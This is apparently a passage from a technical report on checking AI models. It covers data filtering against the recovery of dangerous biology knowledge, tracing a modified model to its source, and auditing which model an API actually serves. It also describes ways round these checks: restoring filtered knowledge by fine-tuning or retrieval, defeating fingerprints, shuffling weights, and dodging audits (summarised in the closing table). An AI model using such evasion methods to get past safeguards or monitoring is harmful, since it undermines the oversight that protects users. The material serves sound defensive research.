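Refusal training teaches a model not to use what it knows. A more radical approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using a branch of biology as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They flagged documents with a list of keywords and, in some versions, used a small classifier to review the flagged ones. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents. They trained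 models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest and saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. This is much better than any result in TamperBench, but the two aren't directly comparable because Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that rely on refusal. A more determined attacker might still succeed by using more text, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion in the original training.

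O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. More fine-tuning tests would not reveal this limit of filtering, and a hash check would not detect the workaround because adding a tool doesn't change the weights. Safeguards trained in afterwards helped somewhat, but none of their combinations with filtering held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information.

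Other studies broadly agree that filtering training data is harder to undo than safeguards added later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing later safeguards. It also discusses Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, whose developers left out the genomes of certain viruses. Other researchers fine-tuned the model on the missing genomes and improved some of the abilities the filtering was meant to limit, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody can tell how much protection the filtering gave. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a developer could restore the removed content for approved users reasonably efficiently through further training, while an adversary would find it quite expensive.

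*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tries to further increase the retraining an attacker needs. It filters the data and also pushes the model away from the unwanted subject at intervals during training. The tests used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for that subject. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. The method makes the model worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved as the models got bigger. However, 1 billion weights is still very small, only DETER's developers have tested it, and the refusal-based defences also looked strong at that stage.

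## Can a modified model be traced to its source?

Suppose the data-centre company starts offering its own language model in September, and the developer suspects it is the 1 March release with some further training. Further training would have changed the hash, so the developer has to infer from the two models' similarity whether one was derived from the other.

Documentation rarely shows where a modified model came from. Publishers on Hugging Face can name a model's parent, but they don't have to, and nobody checks. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parent. It also describes a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group found a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, the analysis went offline,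 and no neutral party could rerun it. People argued over the figure for days before anyone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models.

A model's lineage also matters when nobody has done anything wrong. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the example of an organisation that finds a problem in one model and has to work out which of its other models descend from it.

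### Marks inserted before release

The developer can prepare for such a dispute by putting a watermark, a hidden pattern, into the model before publishing it. Some watermarks are stored in the weights. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a scheme that selects suitable weights by a fixed rule and writes a string of bits into them. The developer can check a suspect model by applying the same rule and reading the bits back, but this requires access to the model's weights. Such marks can survive damage to the model. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), the check still found nearly every mark after the researchers zeroed 10% of the neurons, and the model lost much of its accuracy when they zeroed more than 30%.

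Other watermarks show up in the text that the model writes, so the checker needs only the text and a secret key. The model slightly prefers some words over others in a pattern that the key reveals, and a detector measures how closely a text follows the pattern. Researchers usually set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. *MarkTune* (2025) and *OpenMarkX* (2025) each propose a watermark of this kind and report how many marked texts the detector still caught, at that threshold, after changes to the model:

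| Change to the marked model | Marked texts caught | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | *MarkTune* |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 75% | *MarkTune* |
| Pruning (setting 20% of the weights to zero) | 84% | *MarkTune* |
| Half-and-half merge | 58% | *MarkTune* |
| Half-and-half merge with the unmarked original | 28% | *OpenMarkX* |
| 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths | 43% | *OpenMarkX* |
| 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths | 17% | *OpenMarkX* |

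The two sets of figures come from different watermarks and can't be compared directly, but both fall most under the changes that people make most freely. *OpenStamp* (2026) notes that after instruction fine-tuning, a watermark can stay strong in general text but fade in the model's answers to instructions, which are most of what the hospital would see. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) simulates merges while training the watermark into the model, so that the watermark survives real merges better. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) has the owner check for a mark by querying the suspect model, and adds protection against rivals who falsely claim a model as theirs.

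None of this helps if the developer published the 1 March release without a mark, because the developer can't add one to copies people already have.

### Comparing the weights

A checker who holds both weight files doesn't need a mark, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. The simplest test lists the weights of both models in the same order and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B and its full-precision parent, and 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

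Their tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and combines this similarity with three other measures, including how widely the weights spread in each layer. It converts the result into a probability of descent, reports a match at 0.90 or more, and declines to decide between 0.50 and 0.90. On 13 models with well-documented parents and 107 unrelated pairs, it named the right parent every time and made no false match. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, a tool with a true error rate of 2.8% would get through them all without a mistake one time in twenty:

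(1 − 0.028)¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.05

They aren't independent, since the same few models recur in many pairs, so the true rate could be higher still.

### Subtracting what all trained models share

A dishonest company can shuffle the neurons inside each layer without changing what the model computes. The weights then no longer line up with the original's, so the cosine similarity between them drops sharply. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test that shuffling doesn't affect. The checker needs both weight files but no data, and doesn't have to run either model. The two models must have the same number of layers and the same width.

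Most language models consist of residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. In simplified form, one matrix (W_in) carries the input to a layer of hidden neurons and another (W_out) carries the result back. The test works as follows:

1. For each block, multiply the two matrices: M = W_out × W_in. Shuffling the hidden neurons changes both matrices, but the changes cancel in the product.
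2. Subtract the average of M's diagonal from every number on the diagonal. Training gives M a strong diagonal in any residual network, so this part would make unrelated models look alike.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between what remains of each block in one model and each block in the other, and find the best one-to-one pairing of blocks.
4. Average the similarity over the pairs.

A tiny example shows what the second step does. Take one block from each of two unrelated models, with rows separated by semicolons:

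M₁ = [−3, 1; 0, −5]  M₂ = [−3, −2; 0, −5]

Their cosine similarity is 0.88, almost entirely because of the diagonals. The diagonal average is −4 in both, and subtracting it leaves

R₁ = [1, 1; 0, −1]  R₂ = [1, −2; 0, −1]

whose similarity is exactly 0. In real models the shared part matters much less. Among the small language models that Thakur and Khoury trained, the subtraction cut the average similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015, but the test had already ranked every related pair above every unrelated one without it. The subtraction widens the margin.

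To set the threshold, the checker scores the original against independently trained models of the same shape and takes the highest result. Any suspect that scores above it counts as related. Thakur and Khoury tried this on models with about 30 million weights, built like GPT-2, and on public relatives and lookalikes of Meta's Llama-2-7B:

| Suspect | Score against the original |
|---|---|
| **Small models** | |
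| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned for one pass through the data | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 0.937 (lowest 0.855) |
| Distilled: a new model trained to imitate the original's outputs | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |
| **Llama-2-7B** | |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna | 0.995 and 0.996 |
| Code Llama, after long further training on code | 0.336 |
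| Seven independent models of the same shape | 0.0004 or less |

The gap in scores between related and unrelated models is very large, but the paper gives no false-positive rate because its method guarantees only an upper bound. If the checker has n independent models for comparison, an unrelated model has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of ranking above all of them. For Llama-2, with seven such models, the bound is 12.5%. To guarantee 1%, the checker would need 99 independently trained models with identical dimensions, and hardly any design has that many. The real error rate is probably far below 12.5%, given the gap in scores, but nobody has measured it.

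### Checking weights against knowledge

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, start from the idea that a fine-tuned model keeps some of its parent's knowledge and loses some. If the descent is real, the change in the weights should account for what it lost. The test needs a trusted authority that holds both weight files, the parent's starting weights from before its training, and a set of probe inputs. The authority first builds a third model:

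evolution model = starting weights + parent's weights − child's weights

A weight that started at 0.10 and is now 0.50 in the parent and 0.45 in the child becomes 0.15 in the evolution model. The authority then gives all three models the same inputs. For language models, these are 300 questions from six datasets, with five answers to each. Software turns each model's answers into a list of numbers. A small network, trained on known families, combines the child's list with the evolution model's, and the score is the cosine similarity between this combination and the parent's list.

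Shang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.3 for any descent and 0.7 for a direct parent. Among their ResNet-18 image classifiers, parents typically scored 0.83 to 0.88, grandparents 0.54 to 0.57, great-grandparents 0.39 to 0.45, and unrelated models 0.20 or less.

| Models | Descendants detected | Unrelated models wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, up to three generations | 99–100% | 0–2% |
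| The same, with 10% of weights pruned before fine-tuning | 98–99% | 0–3% |
| Stable Diffusion image generators | 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B family | 97% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B family | 99% | 1% |
| Twenty models from the Phi-4, Qwen-3, Mistral and Gemma families | 98–99% | 1–3% |

Unlike Thakur and Khoury, they state false-positive rates. Their test can also reject a false claim of parentage, such as when somebody steals a model's grandparent and presents it as the parent to take credit for the child. Across four model families, a true parent outscored a false one in 95% to 99.9% of comparisons.

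The language-model results are weaker evidence than they look. Meta has not published the random weights from which Llama's training started, so Shang and colleagues used the finished Llama-3.1-8B as the starting point and tested descent from early fine-tuned versions of it, not from Llama itself. Their paper also offers a proof that agreement between weights and knowledge is a necessary condition of descent, but this doesn't establish descent unless unrelated models never meet the condition. The argument that they never do relies on assumptions about how fine-tuning changes weights, so the case for the method depends on the measured error rates.

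### Tests on outputs alone

Nikolić and colleagues designed a test for cases where the data-centre company lets people query its model but doesn't hand over the weights. The checker sends the same few thousand random prompts to the suspect model, the developer's model and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often the developer's model and each control pick the same next word as the suspect.

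Suppose the suspect agrees with the developer's model on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts (50%) and with the closest control on 1,380 (46%). A standard test for comparing two proportions gives

z = (0.50 − 0.46) / √(2 × 0.48 × 0.52 / 3,000) ≈ 3.1

A value that high would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times, so the checker reports that the model descends from the source. With 300 prompts and the same percentages, z would be about 1, which occurs by chance 16% of the time, and the checker would not report descent. The method repeats the comparison for every control and limits the overall risk of a chance match to 5%.

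That 5% covers only luck in the choice of prompts. Two medical models trained independently on similar texts may really agree more often than the controls do, and using more prompts makes such a false match more likely. With 3,000 prompts on public models of up to 4 billion weights, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true descendants.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model makes the same mistakes as the developer's model. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions to which the developer's model gives the same wrong answer in most orderings of the options, while an unrelated background model usually does not. The suspect model answers each question with the options in four different orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the developer's model. With the threshold set to allow 1% false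 positives, the test caught 86 of 98 related pairs. Four earlier methods caught between 7% and 19%, largely because a chat layout changes how a model responds. When every model received the questions as plain text, the best of the four caught 82% and *Stemma* caught 90%.

A third method uses the developer's training records. Language models memorize text better if it appears late in training, so a descendant's outputs should correlate with the order of the developer's training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that if the developer shuffled the data randomly, the chance of a false match can be calculated exactly, whatever the data contained. The test therefore doesn't need well-chosen control models. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens of the suspect's text, while another needs only a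 few hundred but requires retraining.

### Distillation, pruning and merging

If the company distilled the developer's model into a new one, the new model would share no weights with the old. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no comparison of weights can detect this. The 0.002 in Thakur and Khoury's results is correct by their definition, which doesn't count a distilled model as a descendant, but a developer whose licence forbids distillation would want to know that it had happened.

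Shang and colleagues tried to recover the link to the original by distilling the suspect model back into the original's structure and testing the result. When the thief's copy classified 65% of images correctly, against 90% for the original, they detected 76% of cases, which they call "almost perfect". With a worse copy, at 49% accuracy, they detected 36%. They tested only image classifiers, and nobody has shown that the method works for large language models. The distilled models in *Stemma*'s benchmark don't provide that evidence, because their makers started from the base model's weights and trained them further on another model's answers.

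Pruning is less of a problem because it also damages the model. Thakur and Khoury's simplest networks still scored at least 0.58 with 85% of their weights set to zero, while unrelated networks scored at most 0.20. Heavy pruning substantially reduced Shang and colleagues' detection for language models, but by 50% pruning the models wrote much worse text.

A merged model's weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one parent, 0.6 in the other and 0.3 in the merged model, the mix was three parts of the first parent to one part of the second. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the proportions from about half a million sampled weights at once. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, they recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The tool still labelled the case "ambiguous", because two of the parents were near-copies of each other and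 the merging method had added noise. The checker must also supply the list of possible parents. If the true parent is missing, the method gives percentages for more distant ancestors instead.

Both weight comparisons fail when the number of layers changes. SOLAR-10.7B extends a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool returned "no match" for the two models, with a note that the layer counts differed.

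### A distributor who wants to hide the source

Most of these results come from models modified by people who were not trying to hide the source. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both exclude distributors who adapt a model to beat the test. Zhang and colleagues note that their questions come mainly from one public collection, so a distributor could train the model to answer that kind of question differently. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) acted as a malicious host and defeated all ten recent fingerprinting schemes they tested while keeping the models useful.

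Thakur and Khoury went further than most in attacking their own method. They shuffled neurons in public descendants of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each time, plain cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal, while their score changed by less than one part in ten million. They then altered a small network specifically to lower its score. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated network raised the error on the network's task by 1.5%, which a thief might well accept. Pushing the score reliably below that level raised the error by 12%. They did not run this attack on a language model, so how much it would raise the error of one is unknown.

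Shang and colleagues fine-tuned models on wrong answers to the authority's probe questions. Language models were the most vulnerable. Their remedy was to use questions the distributor had not seen. The distributor still has to hand over the weights, which Shang and colleagues expect the owner to obtain through a legal complaint.

### What a match is evidence of

A match is evidence that one model descends from another, with an error rate measured on particular models. How convincing it is depends on how likely descent seemed before the test. *Stemma* reports catching 88% of descendants and flagging 1% of unrelated models. If a developer already thought there was a 50% chance that a company had used its model, a match at those rates raises the probability to about 99%. If the developer picked the company at random from a thousand, one of which had used the model, a match raises the probability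 only to about 8%. Scanning all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face at the same threshold would produce about 29,000 false matches. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a score without licences, development records or other technical evidence.

Most of the tests also give the same score in both directions, so they can't establish which model came first. If the developer had built the 1 March release on an earlier open model and the company had started from that same model, the two would match although neither came from the other. Shang and colleagues set a higher threshold for direct parents to separate such cases, and a dated signature on the developer's release would help settle the order.

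A high score also doesn't measure how the model behaves now. Llama-2-7B-chat scores 0.995 against its base model, although Meta trained it further to make it respond differently. The hospital could learn with near certainty that the company's model descends from the one the developer tested in February and still not know whether it refuses the same requests. It wouldn't know who changed the model either, since the company may have downloaded a copy that somebody else had already altered.

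## Can an outsider check which model is running now?

Suppose the hospital pays the data-centre company for answers instead of renting its chips. The contract promises the developer's 1 March release at full precision. The hospital's software sends each request through an API, an interface between programs, and gets text back. The company could save money by running a 4-bit copy, or by passing one request in ten to a smaller model, and no single answer would look wrong. A lineage test would not rule this out, because the company could hand over the right weight file and serve answers from another.

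### Comparing two piles of answers

A language model normally picks each token at random from the likely ones, so two identical copies can answer the same question differently. The hospital can still collect many answers from the company and many from a copy it trusts, then use a two-sample test to check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test for models behind an API. They measure how alike two answers are by counting the positions where both have the same token, and then calculate

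distance = agreement within pile A + agreement within pile B − 2 × agreement between A and B

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the company match at 14, and one answer from each source match at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sets of answers came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to 0. The tester can estimate how large a distance chance can produce by shuffling all the answers into two new sets and repeating the calculation many times. If the original distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

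In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. It detected almost every swap of one model for another, but only about 75% of swaps between two sizes of Llama-3.1.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried such a check on 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. Nine companies ran the endpoints, and each endpoint served one of four Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights at both of two common precisions, the study's criterion for deviation. Each audit cost less than $1.

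Every Perplexity endpoint failed. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. This does not prove that Perplexity swapped the model, because its answers were less varied than the reference answers, and a changed sampling setting can also reduce variety.

### Audits since 2024

Gao and colleagues sent each prompt about ten times, so a dishonest provider could spot the repetition and route those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt only once and take the prompts from real conversations. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model 100 times on each prompt and ranks the provider's answer among those 100 answers by how predictable its words are. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to have any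 rank. If the ranks bunch together over 100 prompts, something is different.

This test often caught 4-bit copies but nearly always missed 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral models. Zhu and colleagues also found that Gao and colleagues' test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in every trial because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they put the space back, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

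Harmless differences like that space are the main difficulty for audits of text. An honest provider may penalise repetition, or add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text). *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate such choices from a swapped model:

1. The auditor runs the claimed model on each answer and scores how much more surprising the answer is than a typical one.
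2. The auditor adjusts the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores centre on zero. This absorbs shifts that affect the whole batch.
3. The auditor counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and compares the count with what honest set-ups produce.

The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on all 26 honest endpoints. When the researchers replaced 10% of 200 answers with another model's, the test's power, or chance of detecting the substitution, was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests, set to tolerate the same variety of honest providers, had zero power against the same rate of substitution. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

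*API-TAIL* did poorly at detecting one substitute that a provider might well choose, the previous release of the same model at the same size. When the developer's own platform served that release with ordinary user settings, the test never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

All three methods can compare an endpoint with open weights, but the hospital might want a closed model through a relay, a company that resells access to other firms' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the relay with the official endpoint by asking both to choose from short lists of numbers, letters or colours, since different models favour different options. With 250 requests spread over five such questions, the audit distinguished most pairs of the 16 models and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Because the audit compares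 behaviour rather than weights, a relay that serves the right model can still fail if it overrides the user's settings.

Buyers have reason to check which model a service is running. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs" in 187 academic papers. These are unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 without regional limits. Of the 24 endpoints they tested at three of the services, 11 failed a fingerprint check of the model's identity and three more deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services. The researchers treat a fingerprint as supporting evidence, not proof, and warn that an endpoint that passes in one period may not stay consistent.

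### Watching for a change

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test cheap enough to run every hour. It uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. About 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. Each request sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token. Because the probabilities vary slightly between requests, the test compares the averages of one day's 24 checks with the next day's. At GPT-4.1 prices, this costs $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

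Researchers watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The changes may therefore have been new weights, new software or new hardware.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for endpoints that return only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At the lowest temperature, a model returns the same token every time if one is clearly the most likely, but if two are tied, it returns sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and then one of the two tokens stops appearing. To find ties, the program sends random inputs three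 times each and keeps those that produce different outputs. On most commercial endpoints, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

Frequent testing brings back the problem of false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run hourly, would raise about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues avoided this by waiting for a signal at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses e-values, statistics that accumulate evidence from one check to the next, so the monitor can check the result at any time.

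These monitors compare an endpoint with its own past behavior. If the company had installed the 4-bit copy before the first check, every later check would show no change. The hospital would need an audit against the true weights on the first day and a monitor after that.

### Re-running a sample of answers

Most of the variation between honest answers comes from random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a seed. A verifier who has the seed can reproduce them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this to check answers token by token. Many inference programs (inference means running a finished model) add a random number to each candidate token's score and take the highest total. For example:

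fever: 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3

infection: 1.9 + 0.5 = 2.4

The verifier expects "infection". If the company's answer has "fever" at that point, the gap from the expected choice is 0.1, which rounding might explain. A gap of 3 would be much harder to explain.

Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server processes requests in groups of varying size, which changes the order of the additions. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with random choice switched off, produced 80 different outputs. *Hawkeye* (2026) traces much of the difference between GPUs to the way their specialised units accumulate sums.

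When the provider and verifier shared a seed, more than 98% of their tokens still matched. Averaging the gaps between the two over 300 tokens distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. Detecting that the model's working memory had been rounded to 8 bits took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. If the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations, two tokens are enough to detect a 4-bit copy. However, this record shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote the text.

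The token check adds no overhead for the provider, and the verifier can read a finished answer in one pass, three to five times as fast as writing it. Re-running 1% of the answers would take no more than about 1% of the original computing. The verifier needs the weights, the full prompt including any hidden instructions, the sampling settings and the seed. This is feasible for the hospital because the developer published the weights. If the company refuses to share seeds, the hospital can ask some questions at temperature zero, where the model makes no random choices.

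Suppose the company answers 1% of requests with another model. If the hospital re-runs 300 answers that it picks at random from its own records, the chance that at least one came from the other model is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and a long answer may be enough to judge by itself.

Other researchers try to remove the noise instead of tolerating it. *EigenAI* (2026) controls the hardware and software so that two runs agree bit for bit and the verifier only has to test for equality. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) leaves the provider's software unchanged and emulates every rounding decision on an ordinary processor. This emulation predicted the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia chip. Requiring an exact match also leaves a provider less room to hide extra computation behind supposed rounding errors.

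The owner of a closed model will not give customers the weights. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records hashes of intermediate results, and the customer then recomputes a sample of the steps inside a trusted execution environment. This protects the weights, but the customer has to trust the hardware.

### Inference that reports its own weights

In attested inference, the trusted execution environment running the model hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the hash into a signed report. The hospital compares this hash with the one in the developer's signed release. The report also contains the environment's public key, so if the hospital encrypts its requests with that key, no other machine can read them.

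The slowdown from confidential computing is now modest. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% throughput loss on Nvidia's H100, which shrank as inputs and batches grew. They also ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights inside Intel's trusted execution environments without a GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports a loss of 1% to 3% on the B200 when the system is well configured and 30% to 40% with stock settings. Part of the loss is a fixed delay each time the processor and GPU exchange data, which larger batches spread over more requests. The rest comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, so it matters most for models too large for one chip.

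The hospital learns exactly which weights produced its answers if the hardware's signing keys are safe. That is a large assumption because the company owns the machines, and researchers have forged attestation reports with equipment costing less than $1,000.

### Apple's check before every request

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests from Apple devices on servers, and each request depends on a new check. In the announcement, quoted on the developer Simon Willison's blog (2024), Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release and to enter each release in an append-only public log. Nobody can remove a signed entry from the log without detection.

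An iPhone encrypts its request and locks the encryption key so that only certain servers can open it. According to Apple's text as it appears on the ComputerBase forum, these are servers "whose attested measurements match a software release in the public transparency log". The attestation is binding because a server with other software would receive data it cannot read.

The server could still change after the phone has checked it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* therefore rules out privileged access to a running server for Apple staff, including any way to load additional software. It also requires that an attacker be unable to target a chosen user's data without trying to break into the whole system. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits said this last idea was new to machine learning. It also approved of the secure start-up that Apple borrowed from the iPhone, though the assessment's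 full title describes the design as "not without flaws".

Users still have to trust Apple, which makes the phone, designed the original servers and decides which releases enter the log. But the log makes a secret release much riskier for Apple, because phones will not send data to a server whose software is missing from the log. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the system to Google's cloud, where Apple devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. This is closer to the hospital's situation, because the party that approves the software does not own the building.

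### Tying a test result to the weights

A public log of software does not show how well a model behaves. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, link a test score to a set of weights and then to each answer that a customer receives. In their design, the model's owner does not have to show the auditor the weights, and the auditor does not have to show the owner the test questions:

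1. If the model needs quantizing, a trusted execution environment does it and signs a statement that gives the hash of the original and the hash of the smaller copy.
2. The owner sends encrypted weights to a fresh environment, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The environment runs the test and releases one overall result. It signs the result together with the hashes of the weights, code and questions, and a public log stores the signed statement.
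3. When the model goes into service, another environment fetches that statement and refuses to run any weights whose hash does not match.
4. With each answer, the customer gets a signed statement that ties together the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

This would let the hospital check the developer's February score on every request. The first step also solves part of the quantization problem, because a signature connects the small file to the large one.

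Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the same model at higher precision on an ordinary GPU, so a 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes instead of a second and a half. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 against $0.12, about 48 times as much. (The figure of 21.7 in the paper's introduction compares the GPU with ordinary processors outside an enclave.) The team expected a version on suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times, and the later measurements on the H100 and B200 suggest it could be far lower.

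The 4-bit copy answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and the higher-precision version 58.9%, so a score for one would not hold for the other. The design also cannot correct a poor test. If the auditor's questions miss a dangerous behaviour, the score will miss it too, and every answer will still carry a valid signature for that score. Customers also have to trust the maker of the environment. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would let customers choose which maker to trust, but one broken environment would then be enough to leak the weights.

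### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then proves that a given answer came from running those weights on the customer's request. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer without having the weights or trusting a chipmaker.

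Producing the proof is the slow part. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, and another that took 803 seconds for each pass through a model with 13 billion. At one pass per token, the second system would take more than 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the fastest earlier system needed 71 to 93 times as long as the GPUs take to process the same text. Most such systems also prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. The real model uses rounded fractions, so an honest provider's answer may not match the proven version's.

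Song's design does not change the running model. It records the model's calculations and afterwards proves that a random sample of them was correct to within rounding error. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, generating a proof took 450 seconds on a GPU. The proof was 8 megabytes, and proofs of that size take about 10 milliseconds to check. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, Song proved a narrower statement in 1.5 seconds, with the relevant parts of the weights made public. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified much of the security argument. Song has not yet proved that the fast version hides everything it should.

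Sampling means that some cheating gets through. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong and the proof covers k random pieces, the chance of missing every wrong piece is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

Song's default is σ = 0.5 with k = 105, which gives a provider that gets half the computation wrong at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of passing on one attempt. The chance has to be this small because a dishonest provider could keep generating proofs until it got a lucky sample. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. To give the same guarantee against a provider that gets 10% of the computation wrong, k has to rise to 691, which makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

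At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half the computation, or replace almost half the tokens, every time and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheats are cruder. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every piece of that answer wrong, and mixing two models within one answer means keeping both in memory. Song also describes a contrived shortcut that could save about 70% of the work of reading a long prompt while barely showing up in the sample. The guarantee doesn't cover this shortcut, and its effect on answer quality is unmeasured.

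The proof covers hidden instructions as well as weights, while a hash of the weight file covers only the weights. But a commitment conceals the model, so the hospital would still need evidence that the committed weights are the ones the developer tested in February.

### A switch after the audit

Suppose the company passes an audit on 1 March and installs a cheaper model on 2 March.

| Method | Would it reveal the switch? | How the company might escape |
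|---|---|---|
| One audit of the text | No | Serve the right model on 1 March |
| Repeated audits of the text | Probably, if the cheaper model answers enough requests | Recognise the auditor's requests and send them to the right model |
| Hourly monitoring | Yes, typically within a day or two | Keep the old model for the one-token requests |
| Re-running ordinary answers | Yes, if the sample includes affected answers | Switch so few answers that the sample misses them |
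| Attested inference | Yes, at the next check of the weights' hash | Steal a signing key |
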